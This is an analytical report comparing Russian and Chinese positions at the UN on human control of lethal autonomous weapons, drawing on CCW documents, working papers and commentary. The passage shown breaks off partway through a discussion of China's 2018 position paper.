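# Russian and Chinese positions on human control of lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, compared with the US position

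## Autonomous weapons, human control and the UN forums

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, mostly in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and more recently also in the General Assembly in New York. They disagree about how much human involvement is needed, and at what point, for the use of such a weapon to be lawful, and about whether a new treaty should settle this. Russia and China both say at UN meetings that people must keep control of these weapons, and the United States calls for human judgment over the use of force, but the three governments mean different things by these words and want different rules.

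States have no agreed legal definition of LAWS, and Russia, China and the United States each include different weapons in the category. Most descriptions share a core, however. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomous weapons as those capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention. The Geneva negotiators' *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that their chair repeatedly revised, likewise covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. LAWS are hard to define partly because autonomy comes in degrees. The negotiators' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) notes that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy. For example, a missile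 may steer itself but hit only a target that a pilot chose.

### Approving, supervising, launching

In a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes at length, the UK Ministry of Defence gave an example much like a drone that patrols an area looking for tanks. The aircraft reports what it finds to a supervisor, and a human authorises any attack. The ministry remarked that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors.

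People in the field say a human is "in the loop" if a drone must wait for an operator to approve each attack. The human is "on the loop" if the drone picks a tank and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the operator only launches the drone and has no say afterwards in which tank it hits.

Some weapons already need a person only to launch them. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of the Harpy, which loiters over a wide area and attacks without human approval of the specific target. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against rockets, are also highly automatic. UNIDIR suggested studying them because they had caused so little alarm.

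Supervising a weapon can differ little from merely launching it. An operator who has half a second to object, or whose radio link the enemy has jammed, is not really supervising. But an operator who only launches a weapon still decides some things, such as where it operates and for how long. People who defend the use of ship-mounted anti-missile guns argue that the operator knows what sets off the sensor and controls when and where the gun runs. Much of the dispute among governments is over whether that is enough control.

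### "Meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign organisation, considered this promise too vague. Someone always sets a few parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon could already be described as under human control. In an April 2013 paper, the organisation called instead for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. UNIDIR credits it with coining that phrase.

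Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects there. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but in Article 36's view, human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings. The patrolling drone would meet the standard if an operator looked at each tank and its surroundings before ordering the shot, but not if it spent a day hunting across several villages on a single order.

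The organisation wanted a treaty that required this control and banned weapons without it. Other campaigners quickly adopted the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, was still calling for binding rules to preserve human control.

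The phrase "meaningful human control" has no agreed legal meaning. No treaty in force contains it, and people often use it to mean different things. UNIDIR pointed out in 2014 that many speakers had already dropped the words "over individual attacks", so the control might apply to the weapon as a whole, to its critical functions or to each strike. People also disagree about what "control" means. For some, it means that an operator makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target. Others think engineers can supply enough control beforehand by designing a weapon that behaves reliably and predictably. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* quotes a briefing in which Article 36 itself treated the rival phrases "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement as the same or a similar idea, which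 may suit governments with narrower aims.

UNIDIR doubted that states needed a precise definition of meaningful human control, since the law of war also leaves "unnecessary suffering" undefined. But that term appears in binding treaties, and states have accepted the duty even where they disagree about its limits. They have not yet accepted a duty to maintain meaningful human control. A strict definition would also cause problems. According to UNIDIR, the military analyst Paul Scharre observed in 2014 that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the time.

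The negotiators in Geneva have therefore tried other wordings. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to delegates in May 2025, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired their group from 2024 to 2026, proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He also asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened. "Probably not," he answered, "but where exactly do we draw the line". The text his group adopted in September 2026 requires control and human judgement. At its adoption, however, Turkey said it understood that the text by itself created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

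### Distinction, proportionality, precaution and weapon reviews

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs every weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

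If a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the tank after the drone has taken off, an operator who must approve the shot can withhold approval, and a supervisor can stop the shot if there is time. If nobody is watching, the outcome depends on whether the software recognises the bus and what its designers programmed it to do next.

In 2011 the UK ministry thought that an attack without human authorisation would be "entirely legal", provided the system could be shown to assess these legal principles properly. It admitted that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard, and expected the necessary artificial intelligence in under 15 years. Article 36 replied that this was not a software problem. It argued that nobody can say when civilian harm becomes excessive, that this requires a person's moral judgment under the law, and that the law itself develops through people choosing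 to comply and arguing over what compliance means. This argument is strong for proportionality, but weaker for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, where there may be no civilians at risk. The UN General Assembly did not take a side in resolution 80/57 of 2025. It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and recognised that new technologies might help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

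Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also obliges each party to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules. For the drone, reviewers would have to assess how well it distinguishes a tank from a tractor, in what terrain, and under what limits on its use. The expert group added in 2018 that states must review modifications that significantly change how they use an existing weapon, which matters for systems whose behaviour can change with a software update.

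Each state conducts its own weapon reviews, and no international body routinely sees the results. Article 36 noted in 2013 that the UK did not publish its reviews. Governments that consider existing law sufficient rely heavily on these reviews, which outsiders usually cannot examine.

### Geneva by consensus, New York by majority

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. They add protocols to it for particular weapons and have so far adopted five: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons usually have a sixth protocol in mind. The CCW has 128 parties, and in den Bosch stresses that all the major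 military powers are among them.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. They assigned the subject of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is a meeting of government delegations open to every party. Other states, the ICRC and campaign groups may attend and speak. The GGE's schedule for 2024 to 2026 has only ten days of formal meetings a year.

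Both the expert group and the parties decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes only if no state objects. Each government can therefore veto both the text and the mandate to continue talks. In den Bosch defends the practice, arguing that a slow agreement that includes everyone is better than a "quick fix" with limited support among the militarily significant states. But consensus also lets a few delegations weaken proposals that most others support. Austria complained that a few delegations had done this to the group's final text at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

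The General Assembly in New York, by contrast, decides by majority vote, and no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly then votes on them. The resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can also vote to start treaty negotiations. It did so in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. If talks on autonomous weapons moved from Geneva to the Assembly, the states developing those weapons might likewise stay out of any resulting treaty.

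The New York agenda is also wider, covering human rights, unintended escalation and the spread of weapons to new users. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that states supporting a treaty present the New York talks as a complement to Geneva because they do not want to lose a small group of mostly Western governments that accept only the CCW as a forum.

### From 2014 to November 2026

In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots. The CCW parties took up the subject later that year, at the suggestion of Brazil and France. The main dates since then are these:

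- May 2014: the first informal meeting of experts in Geneva. Two more follow, in 2015 and 2016.
- December 2016: the Fifth Review Conference sets up the expert group, which starts work in 2017.
- November 2019: the CCW parties endorse eleven guiding principles.
- 2021: the group fails to agree on conclusions, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In December the Sixth Review Conference tells it to carry on and consider proposals.
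- 2022: proposals pile up. The texts that Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compare range from a complete draft protocol to lists of voluntary good practices.
- November 2023: the parties give the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In December the General Assembly adopts its first resolution on the subject.
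- 2024: the chair introduces the rolling text.
- 4 September 2026: the group adopts its final report, with the set of elements, by consensus.
- November 2026: the Seventh Review Conference gives the group two more years to work out an instrument and, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, leaves open whether it will be binding.

### The eleven guiding principles

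Until September 2026, the guiding principles were the most substantial agreement among all the CCW parties, and delegations still base arguments on them. The CCW's *Final report* (2019) gives them in full. The list opens by affirming that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems and closes by calling the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject. The parties accepted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the principles are political commitments and create no new law.

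The wording on responsibility is firm. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's life cycle. Under principle (d), states must also ensure accountability, including by operating such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

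Principle (c) covers human-machine interaction, the group's broad term for every point at which people shape or supervise a weapon. It was the only addition to the ten principles of 2018, and the ICRC (2019) welcomed it. Under the principle, this interaction should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of the weapon's life, and the amount needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The expert group had listed the possible stages a year earlier, from political direction before development, through research, testing, training and deployment, to use and the assessment afterwards.

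None of the eleven principles contains the phrase "meaningful human control", and none requires a person to approve an attack or to be able to stop one. Governments can cite principle (c) whether they insist on an operator's approval for every strike or rely on careful design and testing and then let the weapon select its targets.

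## Russia's written papers on human control

Since 2018, Russia has said in papers for the expert group and the UN Secretary-General that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but it has insisted that each state choose the form of that control. To maintain that control, Russia relies mainly on careful design, testing and orders given in advance. It now rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which it once thought might be useful.

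These papers are good evidence of what Russia is prepared to defend in public. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, a news report on the 2017 talks, quotes a participant who said that such a paper has to get through many parts of a government first. But the papers do not bind Russia and cannot show what its commanders do. Several of the English versions are unofficial translations, which matters when an argument depends on a single word.

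### A statement without a confirmed source

None of Russia's main papers on control, from 2018, 2019, 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, contains the statement sometimes attributed to Russia that the loss of meaningful human control is inadmissible. The attribution is second-hand, and the exact wording is unconfirmed. If Russia did put the statement in writing, it most likely did so in a document from 2017, when it was still fairly open to the term "meaningful human control".

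In 2017 Russia submitted a working paper to the expert group's first session, listed as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.8 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Defense One dates it to 10 November. In the passages journalists quoted, Russia complained that no working examples of the weapons existed, objected to banning them in advance, and warned that restrictions could hold back civilian technology.

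These quotations also show that extracts can mislead. Defense One joined Russia's complaint about missing examples to a later clause, "this can hardly be considered as an argument" for preventive measures. SOFREP's *Russia derails UN effort to regulate development of ‘killer robots’* prints the sentence before that clause, which shows that "this" refers to earlier treaties that banned weapons before anyone had built them. Russia was arguing that those treaties were a poor precedent.

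Russian delegates also spoke on 15 and 16 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* records that Russia had warned the First Committee in October against "attempts to impose preventive limitations or prohibitions". That warning was not about the loss of control either.

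Russia's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General uses the word "inadmissibility", but it refers to the indiscriminate or disproportionate use of LAWS. Russia stated the same rule in its March 2019 working paper, *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Russian text has "недопустимо", which the translator rendered as "unacceptable". In both documents, Russia restates a limit that already applies to every weapon.

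### Changing views of "meaningful human control"

Russia expressed more concern about lethal autonomous weapons in its early remarks than in its later ones. According to a Human Rights Watch survey of national positions, Russia told the Human Rights Council in May 2013 that these weapons could have serious implications for the foundations of society, "including the negating of human life". It was also concerned about their effect on the international legal order. Russia has nevertheless opposed a treaty throughout the Geneva talks.

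Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher in international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, studied Russia's statements at CCW meetings up to March 2022. She reports that in 2017 Russia accepted that meaningful human control could be a useful concept for the group's debate. Russia was accepting the term for discussion, not as a rule. Nadibaidze cites paragraph 12 of a First Committee speech for this, but elsewhere she cites that speech by page and the Geneva working paper by paragraph, so the remark may come from the working paper.

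By April 2018 Russia doubted that human control could be defined precisely. Its paper *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) argued that states should rely on their own standards and that universal parameters for "significant" human control could "hardly give practical results". It also doubted that anyone could develop criteria for the right level of significance. Yet Russia wrote that it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine", and it named "a due level of human control" among the goals of the talks without saying how to measure that level.

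Some states wanted to define LAWS by two functions, identifying a target and giving the command to fire. In its 2018 paper, Russia objected that this would signal a wish to take these functions away from machines and reserve them for people, which it called "hardly a promising approach". Russia argued that machines might perform them better under certain conditions, and that people set the functions in the first place "through certain algorithms". On this view, programming a weapon is already a way of controlling it. The campaigners at Article 36, by contrast, wanted an operator to start each attack.

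That August, The Moscow Times (2018), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that Russia would support a French and German proposal for a political declaration asserting human control. The report is hard to reconcile with the Russian speeches that Nadibaidze lists from November 2017 to August 2021, which opposed all new measures, including a political declaration. Russia's later papers do not endorse such a declaration.

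In 2019 Russian diplomats added a political objection. Nadibaidze quotes one telling the group in March that judging how "meaningful" control is would be "purely subjective", and that the concept could serve "narrowly focused national interests". In Nadibaidze's account, Russia repeated in November that meaningful human control and degrees of human involvement were subjective and unrelated to law. Human Rights Watch summarises the November speech as an attack on the very concepts of "human control" and "human involvement". Nadibaidze's account fits better with Russia's papers, which continue to affirm human control but reject the word "meaningful".

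Russia's objection to "meaningful human control" then hardened. In the *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia committed itself to human control over LAWS "no matter how «advanced» these systems may be". In the next paragraph, it said that "meaningful human control" was "generally not relevant to the law" and risked politicising the discussion. In the 2024 submission, Russia no longer described this as a risk, stating that such categories "lead only to the politicization of discussions".

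Russia is right that "meaningful human control" has no settled place in law. But that is a weak reason to keep the phrase out of talks about a possible new instrument, because the purpose of those talks would be to decide which terms gain legal force. Russia's complaint that the phrase is vague is more serious, but it applies equally to terms Russia accepts, such as proportionality, and to its own demand that officials have "adequate" knowledge of the weapons they use.

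### The eight means of control

Russia listed eight ways a state can exercise control rather than proposing a common standard. Most of them clearly belong to a particular stage of a weapon's life, though Russia did not organize the list that way.

| Means in the 2024 submission | When people act | What it does during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Increased reliability and fault tolerance | Design | Makes malfunctions less likely |
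| Limits on types of targets | Design or mission planning | Restricts what the weapon may attack |
| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | Mission planning | Restricts where, how long and how much it may attack |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | During the attack | Allows a change of mode or a halt |
| Testing in a real operating environment | Before the weapon enters service | Nothing directly, though it may reveal faults earlier |
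| Admitting only trained people to manage the weapon | Before launch | Improves the decisions of anyone still supervising |
| Control over production | Manufacture | Nothing directly |
| Control over the sorting and disposal of parts | After use | Nothing |

Only intervention and deactivation necessarily take place while the weapon is operating. Training can matter during operation only if the trained person still has something to do. People set the limits on targets, time and area before launch, and those limits continue to restrict the weapon afterward. Control over disposal does not affect an attack and makes sense only if "control" covers a weapon's whole life.

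Suppose a drone is sent to look for tanks. Its makers have tested it, its operators have passed a course, and its commander has limited it to tanks inside a small area for twenty minutes. If no civilians live there, the commander has a fairly good idea of what the drone will hit. Russia's approach, which does not depend on a person approving each shot, works best in these conditions. But if a bus stops beside a tank, the earlier precautions help only if somebody foresaw such a case and the software recognises it, and otherwise someone has to intervene.

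Russia sets no minimum for any of the eight means of control. A state could limit its drone to twenty minutes over one field or to a whole day over several villages, and in both cases say that it had limited duration and area. Russia also did not say that a state must combine the means. It wrote that control "can be exercised" through them, which lets governments choose which ones to use. Russia's list would allow the day-long hunt across several villages, which Article 36's test would not.

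### Whether a person must be able to intervene

Intervention is the only feature that Russia also says a weapon should have. In 2024 it wrote that the design of LAWS should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene to change how the weapon operates, including by switching it off partly or completely. Russia had used the same wording in its March 2019 paper.

The term "upper-level control system" is ambiguous. In the Russian expression, "система управления верхнего уровня", the word "управление" can mean either technical control or military command, so the system might be a command post with officers in it or a computer that coordinates several weapons. If it is a command post, a person can still stop the attack. If it is a computer, Russia may be counting one machine's supervision of another as human control.

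The context somewhat supports the first reading, because the sentence follows a statement that human control is an important constraint and begins "For these purposes". The word "or" supports the second, because Russia uses it to contrast the system with a human operator. Gerald Mako's legal commentary on Russia's position, *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), seems to treat upper-level oversight as oversight by commanders. But Russia does not define the term in any of these papers, and a weapon that only software could switch off would comply with the wording as it stands.

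Another passage of the 2024 submission describes the human operator's role more clearly. It lists nine measures to reduce risk, including continuous monitoring by an operator and "emergency termination of a combat mission by operator's command". But Russia said only that such measures "could be effective", so this is advice rather than a condition for using the weapon.

That advice is also hard to reconcile with Russia's definition of LAWS as fully autonomous equipment that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator", because an operator who watches continuously and can end the mission is involved in it. Perhaps the definition describes how the weapon normally works, and Russia treats the stop command as an exception. This would remove most of the contradiction, but it would not explain the continuous monitoring. If Russia means "any involvement" literally, no LAWS could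 follow the advice.

### Responsibility without direct control

Russia is firmer about who is responsible for the weapon. In 2021 and 2024 it wrote that states and individuals, including developers and manufacturers, are responsible under international law for their decisions to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons. It holds the official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use responsible for that use. In Russia's view, this official should understand how the weapon works and decide whether and how it is advisable to use it.

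Russia's list of restrictions already in existing law includes a decision by the person planning the operation on whether and how to use LAWS. Russia therefore accepts that the law requires a human decision, but places that decision at the planning stage. According to the 2018 paper, commanders making this decision when they set a mission should assess the likely danger to civilians and, if they must use the weapon, take all possible steps to prevent losses.

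Mako concludes that, in Russia's view, a commander can keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without taking part in every engagement. Artillery is a reasonable precedent, since an officer who orders a barrage cannot recall the shells but is still legally responsible for the order. But gunners aim the shells, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets after launch. The longer it operates and the more the surroundings change, the less the commander could have known when giving the order. Naming a responsible person ensures that someone can be punished afterwards, but it does not by itself give that person any influence over the attack.

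In a 2025 submission on military artificial intelligence, Russia wrote that a human "at any time bears responsibility for his decisions to use force" and that the control exercised is based on all the information available when the decision is made. Russia did not say whether "decision" means the order that starts a mission or the choice of each target. If it means the order, the statement is compatible with a weapon that nobody supervises after the mission starts.

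### The case against new law

Russia's central legal argument is that the law of war restricts what people do with weapons, whatever the technology. In 2021 it wrote that this law applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". It opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and thought it premature even to negotiate rules of conduct. Russia took the same view of existing law in a paper for the 2024 meeting of CCW parties (Russian Federation, 2024).

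Russia supports this by claiming that machines make fewer errors than operators and can aim more accurately, so they may reduce accidental strikes on civilians. In 2019 it made this claim about "potential LAWS". By 2024 it had dropped the word "potential" and called it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform a human operator. It has not explained how it knows this about weapons whose existence it had questioned. Its evidence comes from existing automated systems, which it says should not count as LAWS. Nadibaidze also noticed that Russia uses these systems as examples of the benefits but wants them left out of the discussion.

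Russia includes an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that LAWS could reduce, alongside mistakes and poor mental or physical condition. This is nearly the opposite of Article 36's argument that proportionality requires a person's moral judgment. Real cases support both positions, since a soldier's attitudes can lead to a massacre, through hatred, or prevent one, through conscience. A machine without such attitudes would remove both possibilities, but Russia mentions only the harm they can cause.

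Russia's argument that regulation is premature has weakened over time. In 2017 Russia stressed that nobody had a working example of a lethal autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, an American military analyst, replied in Defense One that Russian defence companies themselves claimed to be developing autonomous weapons. Others at the talks noted that contractors such as Kalashnikov were already marketing weapons that could aim and fire autonomously. Russia's worry about dual-use technology is easier to defend, since civilian and military systems often use the same software, but a rule on how armies use a weapon need not restrict research on that software.

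Russia also resists moral arguments for a ban. In its 2021 and 2024 papers, it argues that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for prohibiting a weapon. The first two come from the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war that protects people in cases that treaties do not cover. Mako lists this clause among the rules that Russia considers adequate for governing LAWS, but in the papers Russia uses the clause's language only to argue that it cannot justify a ban by itself.

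Russia presents national weapon reviews as the practical means of enforcement. Its March 2019 paper describes a state-wide system that checks weapons during development and in service, including for compliance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. In the paper, Russia opposes a universal mandatory review procedure and correctly notes that Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings. It is willing to exchange good practice voluntarily, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

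Since 2018 Russia has repeated that the specific forms and methods of control should remain at the discretion of states, and since 2021 it has added that direct operation is not the only way to ensure control. It fears that a common definition would sort weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the preferences of a few governments. A common standard could be abused in this way, but if every state sets its own, no state can show that another has failed to keep control.

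### The papers of 2025 and 2026

Russia's two most recent papers on control cover military artificial intelligence in general, not only LAWS. In the 2025 submission, Russia repeats the eight means almost word for word and keeps the clause about the upper-level control system. It also mentions a 2022 policy document, the armed forces' "Concept" for developing and using weapons with artificial intelligence, and asserts that Russian legislation "fully provides for" the eleven guiding principles.

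The main change in 2025 was a longer list of terms that Russia considers inappropriate. Russia added "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is close to the compromise phrase that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed in Geneva. It rejected this milder wording on the same grounds as the original. It also added "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", which would require that people be able to foresee what a system will do, depend on it, reconstruct what it did and understand why.

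Russia's objection to "reliability" looks odd because greater reliability is the first of its own eight means. In 2021 it had also recommended limits on tasks, targets, duration and area because they could increase "predictability". Russia apparently accepts these qualities as engineering aims but not as standards by which other states could judge a weapon. This fits the rest of its position and lets the state that builds a weapon decide how reliable it must be.

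In June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) set out its views again for UN consultations on military artificial intelligence. It listed the same eight means, with the last translated more clearly as control over "disassembly and disposal". It said that each state sets the forms of control nationally, and that these are "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". It now called reliability, explainability and traceability "subjective" and "non-legal".

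The June paper does not mention "meaningful human control" or the upper-level control system. Russia's policy has probably not changed, since the paper refers readers to Russia's 2025 contribution for its "principled approaches". The paper still lists timely intervention and deactivation, but does not specify who or what should intervene.

The 2026 paper goes a little further on the law than Russia's earlier papers. Russia still considers restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms. But it also wants states to agree on how existing law applies to military artificial intelligence, and says they need a "unified and clear understanding" of this to fulfil their obligations. On that view, existing law is not enough by itself while states disagree about what it requires. Russia proposes further discussion in the expert group under a new mandate after 2026, including "specific recommendations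 and guiding principles", but not a treaty.

### Great-power identity and strategic interest

Nadibaidze examined why Russia takes this position, using Russian written papers and audio recordings from CCW meetings, in Russian and English, from 2014 to March 2022. Nadibaidze selected the statements on autonomous weapons and interpreted them under three themes: international governance, human control and technology. The analysis identifies recurring ideas and relates them to how Russia's leaders describe their country's place in the world. It does not count words or test a statistical hypothesis.

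Nadibaidze sees two main ideas in Russia's insistence that states define human control for themselves and in its suspicion that Western governments would use a common definition for their own ends. One is multipolarity, a world with several centres of power in which no state or bloc dictates to the others. The other is Russia's wish for other great powers to treat it as an equal. The consensus rule suits this wish because it gives Russia a veto, as in the Security Council. Nadibaidze therefore expected Russia's position to be hard to change.

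Most other explanations are based on military and economic interests. In these accounts, Russia wants to catch up with the United States and China in military technology, and a treaty would hinder this. Analysts whom Nadibaidze reviews also mention lobbying by the arms industry, long borders, the cost of soldiers and doubts about the loyalty or competence of lower ranks, all of which would give a government good reason to avoid limits on autonomous weapons.

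Nadibaidze considers these accounts incomplete but does not reject them. Nadibaidze argues that if Russia is behind its rivals, it should want rules that slow them down, yet it opposes such rules. This is a fair puzzle, but strategic interest could explain it. A treaty would restrict Russia too, Russia may expect to catch up, and it may not trust others to comply.

The study also has limits, some of which Nadibaidze acknowledges. Nadibaidze does not claim that identity straightforwardly causes the policy, and does not systematically compare Russia with other opponents of new rules, such as the United States, whose leaders have a different view of the world order. Language about sovereignty is weak evidence for choosing between the explanations, because a government protecting a weapons programme would use it too. The material studied ends a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of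 Ukraine, so it does not include the 2024 to 2026 papers.

Those later papers fit the study's expectation. In June 2026 Russia complained that Western ideas of "responsible application" would give some countries "complete freedom of action" while holding back technology in "undesirable" ones. The complaint is about unequal status, but it is also about who gets to build which weapons, so it fits the strategic explanation equally well. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, had already combined the two explanations in 2017, when he described to Defense One Russia's growing investment in military robots and its long-standing attachment to national sovereignty.

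Nadibaidze suggested that campaigners might make more progress with Russia by talking less about human dignity and more about international stability and technical dangers, such as malfunctions and hacking. The 2026 paper only partly supports this advice. Russia called the inclusion of ethics and human rights "counterproductive", as Nadibaidze would have expected, and was willing to discuss voluntary transparency and confidence-building measures. But it refused to discuss reliability, explainability and traceability as ways of preventing malfunctions.

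## China's written papers on human-machine interaction

China and Russia both say that people must keep control of autonomous weapons and that each country should decide how. Unlike Russia, China has also supported a treaty banning some of these weapons. But the ban it proposes would cover very few weapons, and in recent years it has said that a treaty should wait until "conditions are ripe".

China's papers are much shorter than Russia's. The most detailed, from 2022, is three pages long, and several later documents contain only a sentence or two about autonomous weapons. The papers show which words China is willing to use in public but rarely explain them, and a phrase missing from one document often appears in the next.

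### Interaction, teaming and control

In August 2022 China submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the expert group. In it, China asked countries to "implement necessary human-machine interaction throughout the life cycle" of permitted autonomous weapons, taking into account the weapon's characteristics and operating environment. The wording closely follows guiding principle (c), which China and the other CCW parties had endorsed in 2019.

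The UN issued the paper in English only. China (2022) had circulated the same text in July, labelled "Unofficial Translation", so the original was presumably in Chinese. Other delegations had to work from the English.

The term "human-machine teaming" does not appear in China's 2016, 2022 and 2025 papers, or in its 2024 and 2025 First Committee statements on conventional weapons. Outside analysts use it when writing about Chinese debates on military technology.

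"Meaningful human control" appears once, in the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), where China dismissed it as vague. Gerald Mako nevertheless writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has consistently told the expert group that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. Mako takes this to mean that people keep enough oversight, judgment and accountability over the choice of targets and the attack itself. But the Chinese phrase Mako quotes, "always under human control", is much less specific.

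Campaigners and private organisations still use the longer phrase. Stop Killer Robots and INHR, which organises expert dialogues among the leading AI weapon states, both used it on 31 August 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China did not use it in its remarks that morning.

A rule about interaction can restrict a weapon, whereas teaming is only a way of fighting. Suppose a tank crew sends three drones ahead to look for enemy tanks. The crew and the drones are a team whether the crew approves every shot or hears about the shots afterwards. A rule requiring interaction could oblige the crew to approve each shot, or at least to watch the drones and be able to stop them. Saying that China promises "teaming" therefore leaves out a possible safeguard. Saying that it promises "meaningful human control"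 is also inaccurate, because that is a stricter standard than China has accepted.

Interaction alone is a weak safeguard, though. Typing in a search area before launch counts as interaction, and China did not say how much is "necessary". Elsewhere in its 2022 paper, China more clearly required that people be able to suspend a permitted weapon at any time.

### The 2016 paper

China's first detailed paper was also its most critical of autonomous weapons. In December 2016, China wrote that it doubted such a weapon could distinguish fighters from civilians, that the weapon was "incapable of proportionate decisions", and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for its use. China also predicted that these weapons would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. The only advantage it mentioned was that they suit very dangerous missions, such as those in areas with nuclear, biological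 or chemical threats.

China did not think national weapon reviews could solve these problems, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS "to fill the legal gap". Russia, by contrast, treats national reviews as the main means of enforcement and sees no gap in the law.

Russia and China also had different reasons for objecting to "meaningful human control". Russia doubted that a common definition would work, whereas China wanted a more precise one. China wrote that the human role "requires a strict definition" and that neither "meaningful human control" nor "human judgement" could replace one. "Human judgement" is close to the American standard, so China was rejecting the terms preferred by both the campaigners and the United States. It did not offer its own definition.

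China chose the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model for the new protocol. States agreed on the 1995 protocol before armies had used such lasers widely, which makes it a natural precedent for banning a weapon early. But it bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, not range-finders or other military lasers. A protocol modeled on it could ban one kind of autonomous weapon without affecting the rest.

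### The 2018 ban proposal and the 2021 paper

In April 2018 China submitted another position paper, and a few days later its delegation called for a ban. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, pointed out that the paper no longer supported a binding protocol. China now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, describes China as still endorsing a binding instrument that year. Both accounts can be right, since the delegation may have supported a binding instrument at the meeting even though the paper did not, in which case other governments had two different Chinese positions to choose from.

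China's 2018 paper also greatly narrowed the subject of the talks. It defined LAWS by five traits, one of which is that people neither intervene in nor control the weapon at any point in its task. Read literally, this excludes any weapon whose operator intervenes even once during a mission. The definition does not require the intervention to be informed or to concern the choice of target.

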